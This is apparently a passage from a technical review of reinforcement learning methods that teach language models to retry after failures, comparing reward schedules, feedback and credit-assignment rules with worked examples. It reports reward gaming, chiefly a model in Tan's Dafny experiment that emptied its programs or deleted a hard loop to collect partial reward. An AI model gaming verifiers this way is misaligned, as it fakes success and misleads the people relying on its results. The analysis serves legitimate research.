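The simplest design gives a right answer the same reward on any attempt. Chung and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 Math 1.5B, a small mathematics model, on 8,000 problems. For each problem, they randomly allowed the model one to five attempts and told it how many it had. After a wrong answer, the next message began "Your previous answer is wrong. Try alternatives and refine your answer."

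The reward was +1 for a right answer on any attempt, −0.5 for a wrong answer in the required format, and −1 otherwise. The researchers did not reduce the reward for late success because they wanted the model to explore freely in its early attempts. Their formula adds up the rewards of all attempts, so a wrong answer followed by a right one would earn only 0.5, but the text describes early failures as carrying no penalty. Without a penalty, a model with five attempts has little incentive to answer carefully on the first. The random limit partly prevents this, because on about a fifth of the problems the model is told it has only one attempt.

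Averaged over five mathematics benchmarks, the model trained with multiple attempts solved 45.6 per cent of problems with one attempt, 52.5 per cent with two and 53.8 per cent with four, so most of the gain came from the first retry. A control model, trained on the same problems with single attempts, went from 42.3 to 43.2 per cent with a second attempt. The multi-attempt model therefore corrected about 13 per cent of its wrong first answers on the second attempt, and the control corrected less than 2 per cent.

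This is good evidence that the training changed how the model responds to a failure, but weaker evidence that the model learned to find its mistakes. The control's training did not include the retry message. If the control repeated itself as often as the model Liu and colleagues tested, it would have closed some of the gap simply by giving a different answer. A later section covers this possibility.

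### Less reward for later success

Rewarding success equally on every attempt favours whichever strategy solves the most problems by the last attempt, even if its early attempts succeed less often. Suppose a careful strategy solves 50 per cent of problems on the first attempt and 20 per cent of the rest on a retry, while a loose one solves 30 per cent on the first attempt and 50 per cent of the rest on a retry. The careful strategy solves 60 per cent in total and the loose one 65 per cent, so equal rewards favour the loose one. If success on the second attempt earns only half as much, the average reward is 0.50 + 0.05 = 0.55 for the careful strategy and 0.30 + 0.175 = 0.475 for the loose one, so training favours the careful strategy.

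Liu and colleagues compared equal rewards with two declining schedules, one that falls in equal steps and one that halves the reward with each attempt. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (Tan, 2026), a thesis on training models to write provably correct programs, used a gentler schedule that removes a quarter each time. The table shows the reward for a first success on each attempt.

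| Schedule | Attempt 1 | Attempt 2 | Attempt 3 | Attempt 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Equal steps | 1 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Halving | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.0625 |
| A quarter less each time | 1 | 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.42 |

Liu and colleagues found that all three schedules led to similar success rates, but the model trained with halving used about 10 per cent fewer attempts. This shows only that the model reached right answers sooner, which the schedule rewards, though they interpret it as a sign of deeper reflection before each answer.

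Their method also penalises repeated answers by λ × (1 − distinct answers ÷ attempts), where λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is λ/2 for two distinct answers in four attempts, and zero if no answer is repeated. The share of distinct answers rose from 80 to over 90 per cent during training, but this measure counts any new answer, including a random guess.

In these experiments, the only feedback after a wrong answer was a message such as "Try Again". The main experiments used PPO to train Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a general model with 3 billion parameters, for 200 steps on problems derived from MATH. For comparison, Liu and colleagues trained the same model on single attempts and scored it on five independent answers, counting a problem as solved if any of them was right. On held-out problems of the same kind, the single-attempt model solved 79.7 per cent and the multi-attempt model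 88.5 per cent. Across five models from the Qwen and Llama families, the gain on these problems ranged from 5.5 to 10.9 points, somewhat less than the "up to 14%" in the paper's summary. Allowing ten attempts in training instead of five did not significantly improve the results further.

The improvement carried over to several tests outside mathematics, but some of those tests are easier to pass with repeated attempts. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the 3-billion-parameter model's score rose from 66.8 to 85.2 per cent. Each question has four options, so a model that never repeats an answer will always be right within five attempts by elimination.

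### Rewarding only the reflection

The designs above reward the answers. In *Reflect, Retry, Reward*, Bensal, Jamil and colleagues (2025) instead reward the text that the model writes between two attempts. After a failure, they prompt the model to reflect on what went wrong and write a short explanation that will help it do better. The model then retries the task with this reflection in its context. If the retry succeeds, they reward the tokens of the reflection. They set the advantage of all other tokens to zero, including those of the successful answer.

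This masking is meant to teach reflection as a general skill. If the right answer also received credit, the model would learn to write that kind of answer and might improve at the task without improving at reflection. With the mask, training makes a reflection more likely only when right answers tend to follow it. Bensal and colleagues built their training set from attempts that had already failed and used GRPO to compare several reflections on the same failure. A useless reflection can still earn a reward when the retry succeeds by luck, but such accidents tend to cancel out over many samples.

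They tested the method on two tasks. In function calling, the model must choose the right software tool for a request and fill in its parameters. In Countdown, it must write an equation that reaches a target number using each of three or four given numbers once. The trained models had between 1.5 and 8 billion parameters. The table gives accuracy in per cent for six of the ten combinations of model and task. The last column, calculated from the others, gives the share of failed first attempts that the model corrected, before and after training.

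| Task and model | First attempt, before | With retry, before | First attempt, after | With retry, after | Failures corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function calling, Qwen2 1.5B | 32.6 | 34.8 | 48.6 | 52.9 | 3.3 → 8.4 |
| Function calling, Qwen2 7B | 66.4 | 69.4 | 72.2 | 77.3 | 8.9 → 18.3 |
| Function calling, Llama 3.1 8B | 64.9 | 70.9 | 68.7 | 74.9 | 17.1 → 19.8 |
| Countdown, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 6.0 | 10.2 | 34.9 | 45.0 | 4.5 → 15.5 |
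| Countdown, Qwen2.5 7B | 31.7 | 38.0 | 41.6 | 50.3 | 9.2 → 14.9 |
| Countdown, Llama 3.1 8B | 2.2 | 4.6 | 8.8 | 17.8 | 2.5 → 9.9 |

The share of corrected failures rose in all ten combinations, so the models got better at using a second attempt. But the largest gains came from first attempts, which involve no reflection. The smallest Qwen model achieved the paper's headline gain of 34.7 points on Countdown, and about 29 of those points came from better first attempts.

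Bensal and colleagues' own checks give little support to their suggestion that training on reflections improved the models' reasoning in general. On four standard tests of knowledge, mathematics and common sense, most scores moved by less than one point, and Qwen2.5 7B lost about two points on each of the two mathematics tests. These small changes suggest that the training did little damage to other abilities, but a general improvement in reasoning should have raised at least some of the scores.

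The errors on Countdown also look specific to the task. Before training, the smallest Qwen model broke the rule about which numbers to use in 73.7 per cent of its first attempts, and afterwards in 34.3 per cent. The 7-billion-parameter model used the wrong numbers more often after training (55.6 per cent of attempts, up from 39.1), though it missed the target far less often (2.7 per cent, down from 25.4). The mask kept the answers from receiving credit, but the same weights produce both reflections and answers, and a reflection can contain lessons about the task. The paper compares trained models only with untrained ones, so it does not show whether rewarding the reflection works better than rewarding the answer or training on single attempts.

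The method also needs a model that sometimes succeeds on a retry. Models with 0.5 or 1 billion parameters were too weak at both answering and reflecting, and Llama 3.2 3B could not learn to correct its function calls.

### Feedback that explains the failure

Marking an answer wrong doesn't show the model what to change, but richer feedback can. Such feedback can also help the model learn from problems so hard that every answer in a GRPO group is wrong, where it would otherwise learn nothing. In *MulFeRL*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) use verbal feedback only when the whole group fails.

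For each problem, their program samples eight answers without feedback. If some are right and some wrong, it applies GRPO as usual, and if all are right, it moves on. If all eight are wrong, another model, GPT-4o in the main experiments, reads them and writes a short note that names the main mistake and lists steps to fix it. The program places the note at the start of the reasoning of the model being trained and samples eight new answers. It can do this twice before moving on. The model being trained sees the note but not the failed answers, so the new answers are fresh attempts with advice, not strictly revisions.

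The note helps by making a group more likely to contain both right and wrong answers. If a model solves a problem 5 per cent of the time, the chance that all eight answers fail is 0.95⁸, or about 66 per cent. If the note raises the success rate to 20 per cent, that chance drops to 0.8⁸, or about 17 per cent. A note can also lead to eight right answers, which again leaves GRPO with nothing to compare. For this case, Li and colleagues add a second training rule that pairs each new right answer with one of the earlier wrong ones. The rule raises the probability of the right answer and lowers that of the wrong one, relative to a fixed reference model. The note's own tokens receive no credit.

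The researchers trained two models on 4,000 mathematics problems and tested them on eight benchmarks. In the tests, the models gave one answer per problem and received no feedback. Qwen2.5-7B averaged 39.58 per cent accuracy after ordinary GRPO and 46.26 per cent after MulFeRL. Qwen3-4B averaged 61.24 per cent after GRPO and 68.36 per cent after MulFeRL. Both methods ran for 400 steps, but MulFeRL samples up to 24 answers to a hard problem while GRPO samples 8, so the comparison does not control for compute.

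The quality of the feedback made a large difference. The table shows the average accuracy of Qwen3-4B when different models wrote the notes during training.

| Source of feedback | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (ordinary GRPO) | 61.24 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, a smaller model | 61.32 |
| Qwen3-4B, the untrained model itself | 65.62 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 66.84 |
| GPT-4o | 68.36 |

Notes from the smaller model produced almost no gain, even though they triggered the same extra sampling. This suggests that the gain depends on the content of the notes and not only on the extra attempts. Notes from an untrained copy of the model produced about 60 per cent of the gain from GPT-4o's notes, so most of the improvement did not depend on a stronger model's knowledge.

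Tan studied feedback that is exact but harder to use, from the checker built into the programming language Dafny. The checker tries to prove that a program meets a written specification and, if it fails, reports which condition it could not establish. Tan trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 919 tasks, allowing up to four attempts at each. Before each retry, the model received the task, its latest program and the checker's messages, but no earlier attempts.

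A verified program earned 1, 0.75, 0.56 or 0.42, depending on the attempt. A program that compiled but failed verification earned 0.1, one that did not compile earned 0, and output in an unreadable format cost 0.1. Changing the specification or using a command to skip the proof cost 0.5. (Some work on code generation discounts later rewards for a different purpose, to spread credit over steps, which a later section covers.)

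The model solved 31.1 per cent of held-out tasks within four attempts, up from 5.4 per cent. Tan's abstract gives the starting point as 9.7 per cent, but that figure comes from a 7-billion-parameter model trained on single attempts and scored differently.

The logs of each attempt give little sign that the model learned to repair programs. In the validation logs, 87 runs succeeded on the first attempt, and only 3 of the 233 runs that began with a failure ended in a verified program. In the training logs, 14 of the 558 runs that began with a failure ended in a verified program, and in 293 of the 558 the model later replaced its program with an empty or nearly empty one. In one case, the checker could not prove a condition that had to hold before a substantial loop began, and the model deleted the loop instead of fixing the condition.

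The reward values may explain some of this. A nearly empty program that compiles earns 0.1, the same as a serious program that just misses verification and more than an ambitious one that doesn't compile. Later successes also earn less, so a better first attempt is worth more than a repair. Real repairs occurred but were rare. In one, for a task to find the largest number in an array, the model's fourth attempt split a condition that was too weak into two provable facts: that the number occurs in the array and that no element checked so far exceeds it. Tan concludes that the model learned to write better first attempts before it learned to repair programs reliably.

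### When the feedback is missing in use

A model trained on retries depends on the verifier to request a retry only when an answer is wrong. Every retry in training follows a failure, so the model gets no practice in keeping a right answer. If a user without a verifier sends the retry message after a right answer, the model has been trained to treat the message as proof of an error. Ver@K does not count the right answers that the model would then change to wrong ones.

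Liu and colleagues tested a milder form of missing feedback by replacing the "try again" message with a blank one. Peak performance was more than 8 per cent better with the "try again" message in both training and testing than with the blank message. A model trained with the message but tested without it also did better than one trained and tested without it. The blank message probably still signals a wrong answer, since in their setup a further turn occurs only after one.

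Most users want a good answer the first time, and the evidence that training on retries helps with this is mixed. In Chung and colleagues' experiment, the multi-attempt model scored 45.4 per cent against 43.5 for the control when each had one attempt. Its lead came from two small tests. On AIME 2024, which has 30 competition questions, the difference was two questions. The multi-attempt model answered ten fewer questions correctly on MATH 500 and was 3.6 points behind on OlympiadBench. Liu and colleagues' results also vary. In one analysis, multi-attempt training improved the first answer, but a fuller comparison across training checkpoints showed little difference when each model had one attempt.

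Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, trained models on two attempts with a written critique in between. The second attempt improved, but the first hardly did. The usual objective adds the rewards of both attempts, so a model can raise its total by getting better at following critiques, which doesn't help when it receives none.

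One remedy is to train the model to produce its revised answer from the original question alone. The model answers, receives a critique and revises. The update then removes the critique and the first attempt from the input, and raises or lowers the probability of the revised answer according to its advantage, which is the revision's score minus the average score of the first attempts. Suppose 2 of 8 first attempts are right and all 8 revisions are right. Comparing the revisions with one another would give each an advantage of zero, but comparing them with the first attempts gives each 1 − 0.25 = 0.75. The model therefore keeps learning from its revisions until its first attempts are just as good.

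Their other remedy adds a second training task, predicting the critique. A critique identifies mistakes in far more detail than a single score, and a model that can predict it can also criticise its own answers when no outside critique is available. Song and colleagues report that both methods beat strong baselines on puzzles, competition mathematics and creative writing. In Li and colleagues' comparison with MulFeRL, the critique-prediction method scored 1.5 points above ordinary GRPO on Qwen3-4B but slightly below it on Qwen2.5-7B.

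MulFeRL's gains were measured in tests without feedback, so its models had kept some of what they learned from it. They still did better when they received feedback again. On TheoremQA, a set of questions that require known theorems, accuracy rose with further rounds of feedback from GPT-4o for every method that Li and colleagues compared, although the gains shrank in later rounds.

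## Dividing credit between attempts

When a model fails, tries again and succeeds, training requires a rule for how much credit the failed attempt gets. SCoRe gives it none, and Bensal and colleagues credit only the reflection that follows it. Ildiz and colleagues train for a high Ver@K, the share of problems solved within K attempts, and divide credit by calculating how much a change in each attempt would raise that share.

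### What a failed attempt is worth

A rollout is one run through a problem, from the first attempt to the first right answer or the K-th failure. R is 1 if the rollout ends in a right answer and 0 otherwise. The average of R over many rollouts is Ver@K. Training requires the gradient of this average, which is the direction of small weight changes that raises it fastest.

By the rule behind REINFORCE, that gradient is the average of R multiplied by the gradient of the logarithm of the rollout's probability. The probability of a rollout is the probability of its first attempt, times the probability of the second given the first, and so on. The logarithm turns this product into a sum, with one term for each attempt:

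gradient of Ver@K = average of (R × g₁ + R × g₂ + …)

Here gᵢ is the direction that makes attempt i more likely, given everything that came before it. The sum stops where the rollout stops.

In this formula, every attempt has the same multiplier, the final result R. But R also depends on later attempts, which may succeed or fail by chance. Once the verifier has checked attempt i, R has an expected value, and putting that value in place of R leaves the average unchanged:

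gradient of Ver@K = average of the sum over attempts of [rᵢ + (1 − rᵢ) × Vᵢ] × gᵢ

The verifier's score for attempt i is rᵢ, and Vᵢ is the probability that a later attempt succeeds, given what the model has written so far. A correct attempt is worth 1 and a wrong one is worth Vᵢ, which is 0 for the last attempt because no attempt follows it.

Two wrong first answers can differ in value. An answer with a slip that the model would fix nine times out of ten is worth 0.9, while one that misreads the question, and from which the model would recover three times out of ten, is worth 0.3. A single rollout doesn't reveal these probabilities because it contains at most one continuation of each failed attempt.

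### Three rules and a worked example

Ildiz and colleagues compare three ways of assigning credit. Trajectory-level credit (TL) keeps the first formula and multiplies every attempt by R. Naive attempt-level credit (NAL) uses each attempt's own score, rᵢ, and ignores what happens afterwards. Calibrated attempt-level credit (CAL), the method they propose, also uses the attempt's own score but multiplies its advantage by the estimated chance that all later attempts fail:

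wᵢ = (1 − p̂ᵢ₊₁) × (1 − p̂ᵢ₊₂) × … × (1 − p̂_K)

Here p̂ⱼ is the success rate at attempt j among the rollouts in the group that reach it. The last attempt has a weight of 1. Attempt i is weighted this way because getting it right changes the final result only if every later attempt would have failed.

TL compares each rollout with the rest of its group. NAL and CAL compare attempts at the same position, first attempts with first attempts and revisions with revisions. All three rules use the same rollouts and the same number of weight updates.

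Suppose the model may make two attempts and produces 20 rollouts of one problem. Ten succeed at the first attempt. Of the other ten, eight succeed at the second and two fail both. Ver@2 is therefore 18 ÷ 20, or 0.9. The table shows the advantage of each attempt before any division by the standard deviation.

| Attempt | Number | TL | NAL | CAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First attempt, right | 10 | +0.1 | +0.5 | +0.1 |
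| First attempt, wrong, later corrected | 8 | +0.1 | −0.5 | −0.1 |
| First attempt, wrong, never corrected | 2 | −0.9 | −0.5 | −0.1 |
| Second attempt, right | 8 | +0.1 | +0.2 | +0.2 |
| Second attempt, wrong | 2 | −0.9 | −0.8 | −0.8 |

Under TL, eight wrong first answers get the same positive credit as the ten right ones. The two rollouts that failed twice offset this. Their first answers get −0.9 each, so the ten wrong first answers average (8 × 0.1 − 2 × 0.9) ÷ 10 = −0.1. CAL gives each of the ten that average. TL's updates therefore go in the right direction over many rollouts, but they can go in the wrong direction in any one group, because the credit for a first answer depends on how the retry happened to go.

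The same rule can also penalise good work in a rollout that ends with a wrong answer. *When Credit Turns Against Tools* (2026) examines models that call software tools while solving problems. If a call fails and the final answer is wrong, that call and all later retries get the same negative advantage, even the retries that ran successfully. Rollouts with wrong final answers also contained more retries, so the rule could discourage a model from retrying at all.

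NAL removes this noise but gets the balance between attempts wrong. All 20 rollouts include a first attempt and only 10 include a second, so on average NAL gives the two success rates weights of 1 and 0.5. CAL multiplies the first weight by 1 − 0.8 = 0.2, which makes the weights 0.2 and 0.5.

The right balance follows from the formula for Ver@2. Let p₁ be the success rate of first attempts and p₂ the success rate of second attempts after a failure. If the two rates can change separately, then

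Ver@2 = p₁ + (1 − p₁) × p₂

Raising p₁ by one point raises Ver@2 by 1 − p₂ = 0.2 points, because the second attempt would have corrected most of those failures anyway. Raising p₂ by one point raises Ver@2 by 1 − p₁ = 0.5 points. CAL's pulls match these figures. NAL pulls twice as hard on the first attempt as on the second, although improving the second raises Ver@2 two and a half times as much.

The imbalance grows with more attempts. If a model has four attempts and each succeeds half the time, an equal improvement in any of them raises Ver@4 by the same amount. CAL gives each attempt a weight of 1/8. NAL gives them weights of 1, 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, so the first attempt gets eight times as much weight as the last.

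### The goal that suits the naive rule

NAL is biased only if the goal is Ver@K. With two attempts allowed, the average number of attempts is 2 − p₁, which depends only on the first attempt's success rate, so a rule that favours first attempts reduces retries. Ildiz and colleagues describe NAL as optimising a discounted objective in which later attempts count for less. The discount changes with the model's success rates during training.

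*ReAPO* (Dao, Morton-Ferguson and colleagues, 2026) gives the rule a clearer purpose, which is to reduce the expected number of failures before the first success. It treats retries as a stochastic shortest path problem, a classical reinforcement learning problem where the aim is to reach an end state at the lowest expected cost. Here the end state is a right answer and each failed attempt has a cost of 1. The paper proves that crediting each attempt with its own result lowers the expected number of failures. The proof assumes that a failed attempt affects later ones only through the fact that it failed, that the expected number of further attempts after a failure is the same at every stage, and that the model can continue until it succeeds.

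In the example of 20 rollouts, the best way to divide credit depends heavily on the goal. With two attempts allowed, the expected number of failures is (1 − p₁) + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂), or 0.6. It falls at a rate of 2 − p₂ = 1.2 as p₁ rises and 1 − p₁ = 0.5 as p₂ rises. NAL's pulls of 1 and 0.5 are close to these rates, whereas 0.2 and 0.5 suit Ver@2. Someone who pays for every attempt, or who has no verifier to request a retry, has good reason to prefer NAL.

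### Results on mathematics and mazes

Ildiz and colleagues tested GRPO versions of the three rules. They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, an open model with 4 billion parameters, on mathematics and mazes. For a third task, described below, they trained a model on paths through a small artificial network.

| Task | Attempts allowed | Rollouts per problem | Training runs per rule |
|---|---|---|---|
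| MATH | 2 | 20 | 1 |
| Mazes, 5×5 and 9×9 | 2 | 16 | 5 |
| Mazes, 7×7 and 9×9 | 4 | 16 | 1 |
| Markov chain | 4 | 40 | 1 |
| Markov chain with a trap | 2 | 40 | 1 |

The MATH runs used the standard split of 7,500 training and 5,000 test problems. For each maze size, a program generated 10,000 mazes for training and 1,000 for testing. The model received each maze as a grid of characters and had to write a sequence of moves from start to exit. Training was short, with about 59 batches of 256 problems for two passes through MATH and about 39 for one pass through the mazes. Ildiz and colleagues report learning curves rather than tables of final scores, so the comparisons below only rank the rules, without measuring the gaps between them.

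On MATH, CAL reached the highest Ver@2, followed by NAL and then TL. NAL did best on first attempts and used the fewest attempts per problem. CAL used slightly more attempts, but most of its lead came from correcting a larger share of its failed first answers.

The pattern was the same on the 5×5 mazes, although all three rules ended close to a perfect score and CAL got there first. On the 9×9 mazes, CAL again had the highest Ver@2, but most of the improvement came from better first attempts. CAL also led on both maze sizes tested when the model had four attempts.

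As expected, CAL's weight on the first attempt fell during training as retries became more reliable. With four attempts, weight shifted from the first two to the last two, most strongly on the easier mazes. On the hardest mazes, where retries still often failed, the weights stayed closer together.

The average length of an attempt fell during training on both MATH and the mazes, so longer answers do not explain the gains. The length limits were tight, however, at 512 tokens per attempt for MATH and the 5×5 mazes and 1,024 for the 9×9 mazes. A competition problem can need more than 512 tokens of working, so some of the failed first attempts on MATH may have been unfinished, in which case part of what the model learned was to write shorter answers.

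The maze results with two attempts are the most reliable because they come from five repeated runs, while the MATH result comes from one run for each rule. Dao and colleagues also point out that the MATH comparison has no control trained on single attempts with ordinary GRPO. The comparison can therefore rank the three rules, but it can't show that training with retries was better than training without them.

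### The Markov chain and its trap

The third task, finding a path through a Markov chain (a set of states with rules for moving between them), gives a different ranking. The states are numbered and form a row of groups, and most allowed moves lead to a nearby state. The model receives a starting state and has to write the shortest allowed path to the last state without moving to a lower number. One wrong step makes the whole attempt fail. Ildiz and colleagues fine-tuned the model on correct paths before reinforcement learning.

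CAL learned fastest here too, but NAL came last, behind TL. Ildiz and colleagues suggest that NAL penalises every failed first attempt, even one that helps the model succeed on the retry, while TL gives the first attempt some credit for later success. This could explain why TL beats NAL, but not why CAL beats TL. Like NAL, CAL gives failed first attempts a negative advantage whenever another first attempt in the group succeeds, though a smaller one. A simpler explanation is that NAL puts too much weight on first attempts, while CAL has the same balance as TL with less noise. The experiment does not test either explanation separately.

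The harder version of the task adds a trap. At the start of each rollout, the program randomly picks one of two states near the end of the chain, and any attempt that enters that state fails. The model has to discover which state is the trap by trying, and the trap stays in place for the retry.

A model that has learned everything else about the task still has only an even chance on its first attempt. What it does next decides its score:

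| Second attempt after a failure | Ver@2 |
|---|---|
| Takes the same route again | 50% |
| Chooses between the two routes at random | 75% |
| Takes the other route | 100% |

The middle figure, 75 per cent, is 1 − (1/2)². This is the highest score possible for a model that draws both attempts from the same distribution, however it divides its choices between the two routes. A model that scores above 75 per cent is therefore doing something different on its second attempt.

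During training, accuracy levelled off at about 0.75 before rising further, and CAL left this plateau first. By then, first attempts were already near their maximum accuracy of 50 per cent, so further gains had to come from the retries. NAL still gave first attempts twice as much weight as second ones, even though the remaining differences between first attempts were due to the chance location of the trap.

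A model can score 100 per cent on the trap task without using its failed path, by always trying one route first and the other second. This requires only information about which attempt it is on. The task distinguishes repeated guessing from a systematic retry, but not a fixed order of attempts from a correction based on what went wrong.

### What the proof leaves out

Ildiz and colleagues prove that CAL's average update equals the gradient of Ver@K, but only if the content of earlier attempts doesn't affect later ones. Each attempt can depend only on the problem and on how many attempts came before it. A second attempt can therefore use a different method from the first, but it can't respond to a particular mistake, so the proof doesn't cover correction in the ordinary sense.

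Suppose that, in the 20 rollouts, five of the ten wrong first answers contain a slip that the model always fixes, and the other five take an approach from which it recovers 60 per cent of the time. The average recovery rate is still 80 per cent. The exact formula gives the answers with a slip a value of 1 and the others 0.6. The average value of all 20 first answers is 0.9, so the two groups' advantages should be +0.1 and −0.3. CAL gives both groups −0.1, because it uses one recovery rate for every failure.

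With two attempts, this error affects only the first. No attempt follows the second, so its exact value is its own score, and CAL needs no assumption to credit it correctly. The training signal for making a correction is therefore sound, but CAL doesn't capture which wrong first answers leave the model in a good position to correct itself.

That omission may be an advantage for a user who wants the first answer to be right. Under the exact formula, a wrong answer that the model is certain to correct earns as much as a right one, because Ver@K only weakly requires a right first answer. A later section discusses this incentive. CAL, by contrast, rates a right first attempt above a wrong one when the group contains both, unless the estimated chance of recovery is 100 per cent.

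If the second attempt ignores the first and has the same chance of success, training on retries only gives hard problems more weight. Ver@2 is then 1 − (1 − p)², where p is the success rate of each attempt, and it rises at a rate of 2 × (1 − p) as p increases. A problem that the model solves 10 per cent of the time therefore gets a weight of 1.8, and one that it solves 90 per cent of the time gets 0.2.

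*Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026) reaches the same result in a different way. If a retry starts from the same prompt with no added information, the extra update it produces is, on average, the same size as the ordinary update multiplied by the failure rate. Reweighting the answers already sampled could achieve this effect without any retries. Any further benefit of training on retries must come from the model behaving differently after a failure.

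The claim that CAL is less noisy than TL is also only partly proved. Ildiz and colleagues prove that using the exact value of each attempt reduces the variance of that attempt's update, meaning how much it differs from one group of rollouts to the next. Extending this result to the whole update requires conditions on how the updates for different attempts vary together. CAL also replaces the exact values with estimates, which add noise. The theorem for CAL concerns its average and does not bound that noise.

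The method in the experiments also differs from the one in the proof, because the GRPO version divides the advantages at each attempt by their standard deviation. In the example, the standard deviation is 0.5 for first attempts and 0.4 for second attempts, which changes CAL's pulls from 0.2 and 0.5 to 0.4 and 1.25. The ratio of the first attempt's pull to the second's is then 0.32, when it should be 0.4. The distortion grows as second attempts become more reliable. If 95 per cent of them succeeded, the ratio would be about 0.04 when it should be 0.1.

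The experiments also rescale CAL's weights to average 1 for each problem. This keeps the relative weights of attempts at the same problem but changes the relative weights of different problems.

Ildiz and colleagues keep the division by the standard deviation because removing it slowed learning on the mazes under all three rules, most of all under CAL. Part of CAL's measured advantage therefore depends on a step that the theory does not cover.

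Group size also matters because CAL has to estimate the success rate of retries from the rollouts that reach them, and these become scarce as first attempts improve. If 95 per cent of first attempts succeed, a group of 16 rollouts contains an average of 0.8 retries. Training was more efficient with 16 rollouts per problem than with 10 under every rule, and the difference was clearest for CAL early in training.

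### Later work on the same question

*ReAPO*, released about six months after *Learning to Correct*, is its closest successor. Dao and colleagues call it independent work and consider their own assumption that the content of a failure does not matter "overly conservative". Their method credits each attempt with its own result, as NAL does, but pools all attempts at a problem before computing the average and standard deviation. In the 20-rollout example, 18 of the 30 attempts are right, so the average is 0.6. Every right attempt gets +0.4 and every wrong one −0.6, whatever its position. Dividing them all by the same standard deviation preserves the balance between attempts.

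Dao and colleagues mainly measured first answers and included the control missing from the MATH experiment. They trained with at most two attempts and 16 rollouts per problem, then tested the models on seven mathematics and science benchmarks with one answer per question. Qwen3-1.7B averaged 21.1 per cent after ordinary GRPO and 22.0 per cent after ReAPO, over seven training runs. Qwen3-4B averaged 28.8 and 31.0 per cent respectively, over three runs.

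Retries use extra computation, so part of these gains could come from more sampling. With the smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, on school mathematics problems, ReAPO finished ahead of GRPO even when GRPO had twice as many rollouts per problem or twice as many training steps. ReAPO matched the best accuracy of GRPO with doubled rollouts using 39 per cent fewer tokens. On the 1.7-billion-parameter model, the benefit was mostly a saving in tokens. With one run per method, ReAPO and GRPO with doubled rollouts both averaged 22.1 per cent, but ReAPO generated about 20 to 30 per cent fewer tokens. With a longer response limit, ReAPO led by 23.4 to 22.8 per cent.

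Dao and colleagues isolated the effect of the credit rule by keeping the retries but giving all tokens in a rollout the same reward. On the 0.6-billion-parameter model, this version did worse than ReAPO on first answers. This agrees with the MATH and maze experiments, in which separate credit for each attempt beat a shared reward. It doesn't show whether NAL or CAL is better, because Dao and colleagues did not train a model with CAL.

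In the runs with the 4-billion-parameter model, both attempts shared a limit of 4,096 tokens. Near the end of training, more than half of ReAPO's rollouts hit that limit, compared with under 10 per cent of GRPO's. ReAPO's accuracy fell more sharply than GRPO's after about 600 steps. The reported scores come from step 500, when both methods were near their best on validation problems.

Other methods try to account for what each failed attempt contains. *MURPHY* (2025) trains models to write programs. It samples several revisions of each failed program, showing the model the error messages, and uses the results to estimate how useful that particular failure was rather than treating all failures alike. With eight programs per prompt, a single problem can lead to as many as 512 programs by the third round, and the method discards part of this tree of revisions before it updates the weights.

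The credit a failed program receives in *MURPHY* depends heavily on how the method combines the scores of the program's revisions. One version gives the program the best score among its revisions, and the other averages the program's own score with the discounted mean score of its revisions. Suppose a program fails every test and each of its eight revisions has a 20 per cent chance of success. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.8⁸, or about 83 per cent, so the first version usually gives the failed program full credit, even though the expected score of a single retry is only 0.2. The main experiments on two standard programming benchmarks used this first version. *MURPHY* reports gains of up to 6 points over earlier methods that train on several rounds of feedback.

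Giving a failed attempt generous credit makes more sense when it reveals something the model could not have known. Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, trained Qwen3-4B on games and a simulated online shop. In Minesweeper, the model has to find out where the mines are, and each attempt starts from the same position as the last. They credited each attempt with its own reward plus 0.6 times the reward of the next attempt, 0.36 times the reward of the one after that, and so on.

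This discount factor gives the first attempt an amount of credit between those set by the rules above. In the 20-rollout example, a factor of 0.6 would make the pull on the first attempt 1 − 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.52. A factor of 0 gives NAL's pull of 1, and a factor of 1 gives the 0.2 that suits Ver@2. SCoRe's training collapsed with a factor of 0.8, but its model could earn the reward by copying a right first answer. In these games, a success ends the rollout, so the model never has a right answer to copy.

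Jiang and colleagues report gains of 11 points on the puzzle game Sokoban, 14 on Minesweeper and 19 on the shopping task over models trained on independent attempts. Both kinds of training used 24 attempts per task for each update. Because the retries also came with written reflections on the previous attempt, the comparison does not show how much of the gain came from the credit rule.

All these rules still assign credit to a failed attempt as a whole. A long attempt may be sound until a single bad decision, and credit from a later success could then reinforce that decision along with the good steps before it. *Agent Reinforcement Learning via Pivotal-Aware Self-Feedback Retry* (2026) prevents this by locating the decisive error and passing credit from a successful retry only to the steps before that error.

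## Finding which step deserves the credit

Suppose a model works through a problem in ten steps and drops a minus sign in the seventh. A single reward for the whole attempt penalises the nine valid steps along with the faulty one. The valid steps also appear in right answers, so the unfair penalties partly cancel out over many samples, but they still slow learning. A failed program raises a similar problem, since it may be one line away from working and the next attempt may keep almost all of it.

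### Returning to the faulty step

A reset returns a failed solution to an intermediate point, and the model continues from there several times. The continuations share everything before that point, so any difference in their results must come from what follows it. Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) built two training methods on this idea in *Credit Assignment with Resets in Language Model Reasoning*. Random-Reset Policy Optimization (RRPO) picks the point at random. Self-Reset Policy Optimization (SRPO) asks the model which step contains the first error and restarts just before that step.

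In both methods, the model writes one reasoning step at a time, up to a limit of 20. The training program samples solutions to a problem until one fails, then collects two groups. In the standard setup, one group has four solutions written from the start, and the other has four continuations from the reset point. The program computes advantages within each group and, in the second group, applies them only to the new text. If the model names step seven and one of the four continuations succeeds, the successful text from step seven onwards gets an advantage of +1.73 and the three failures get −0.58 each. Steps one to six get no credit or blame from this group.

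To find the faulty step, SRPO uses a prompt that states that the model's answer is wrong and requests the number of the first step the model cannot justify. Training does not reward the model for choosing the right step. The continuations leave out the faulty step and everything after it, so the model restarts partway through instead of revising a complete answer. After training, it solves problems in a single attempt.

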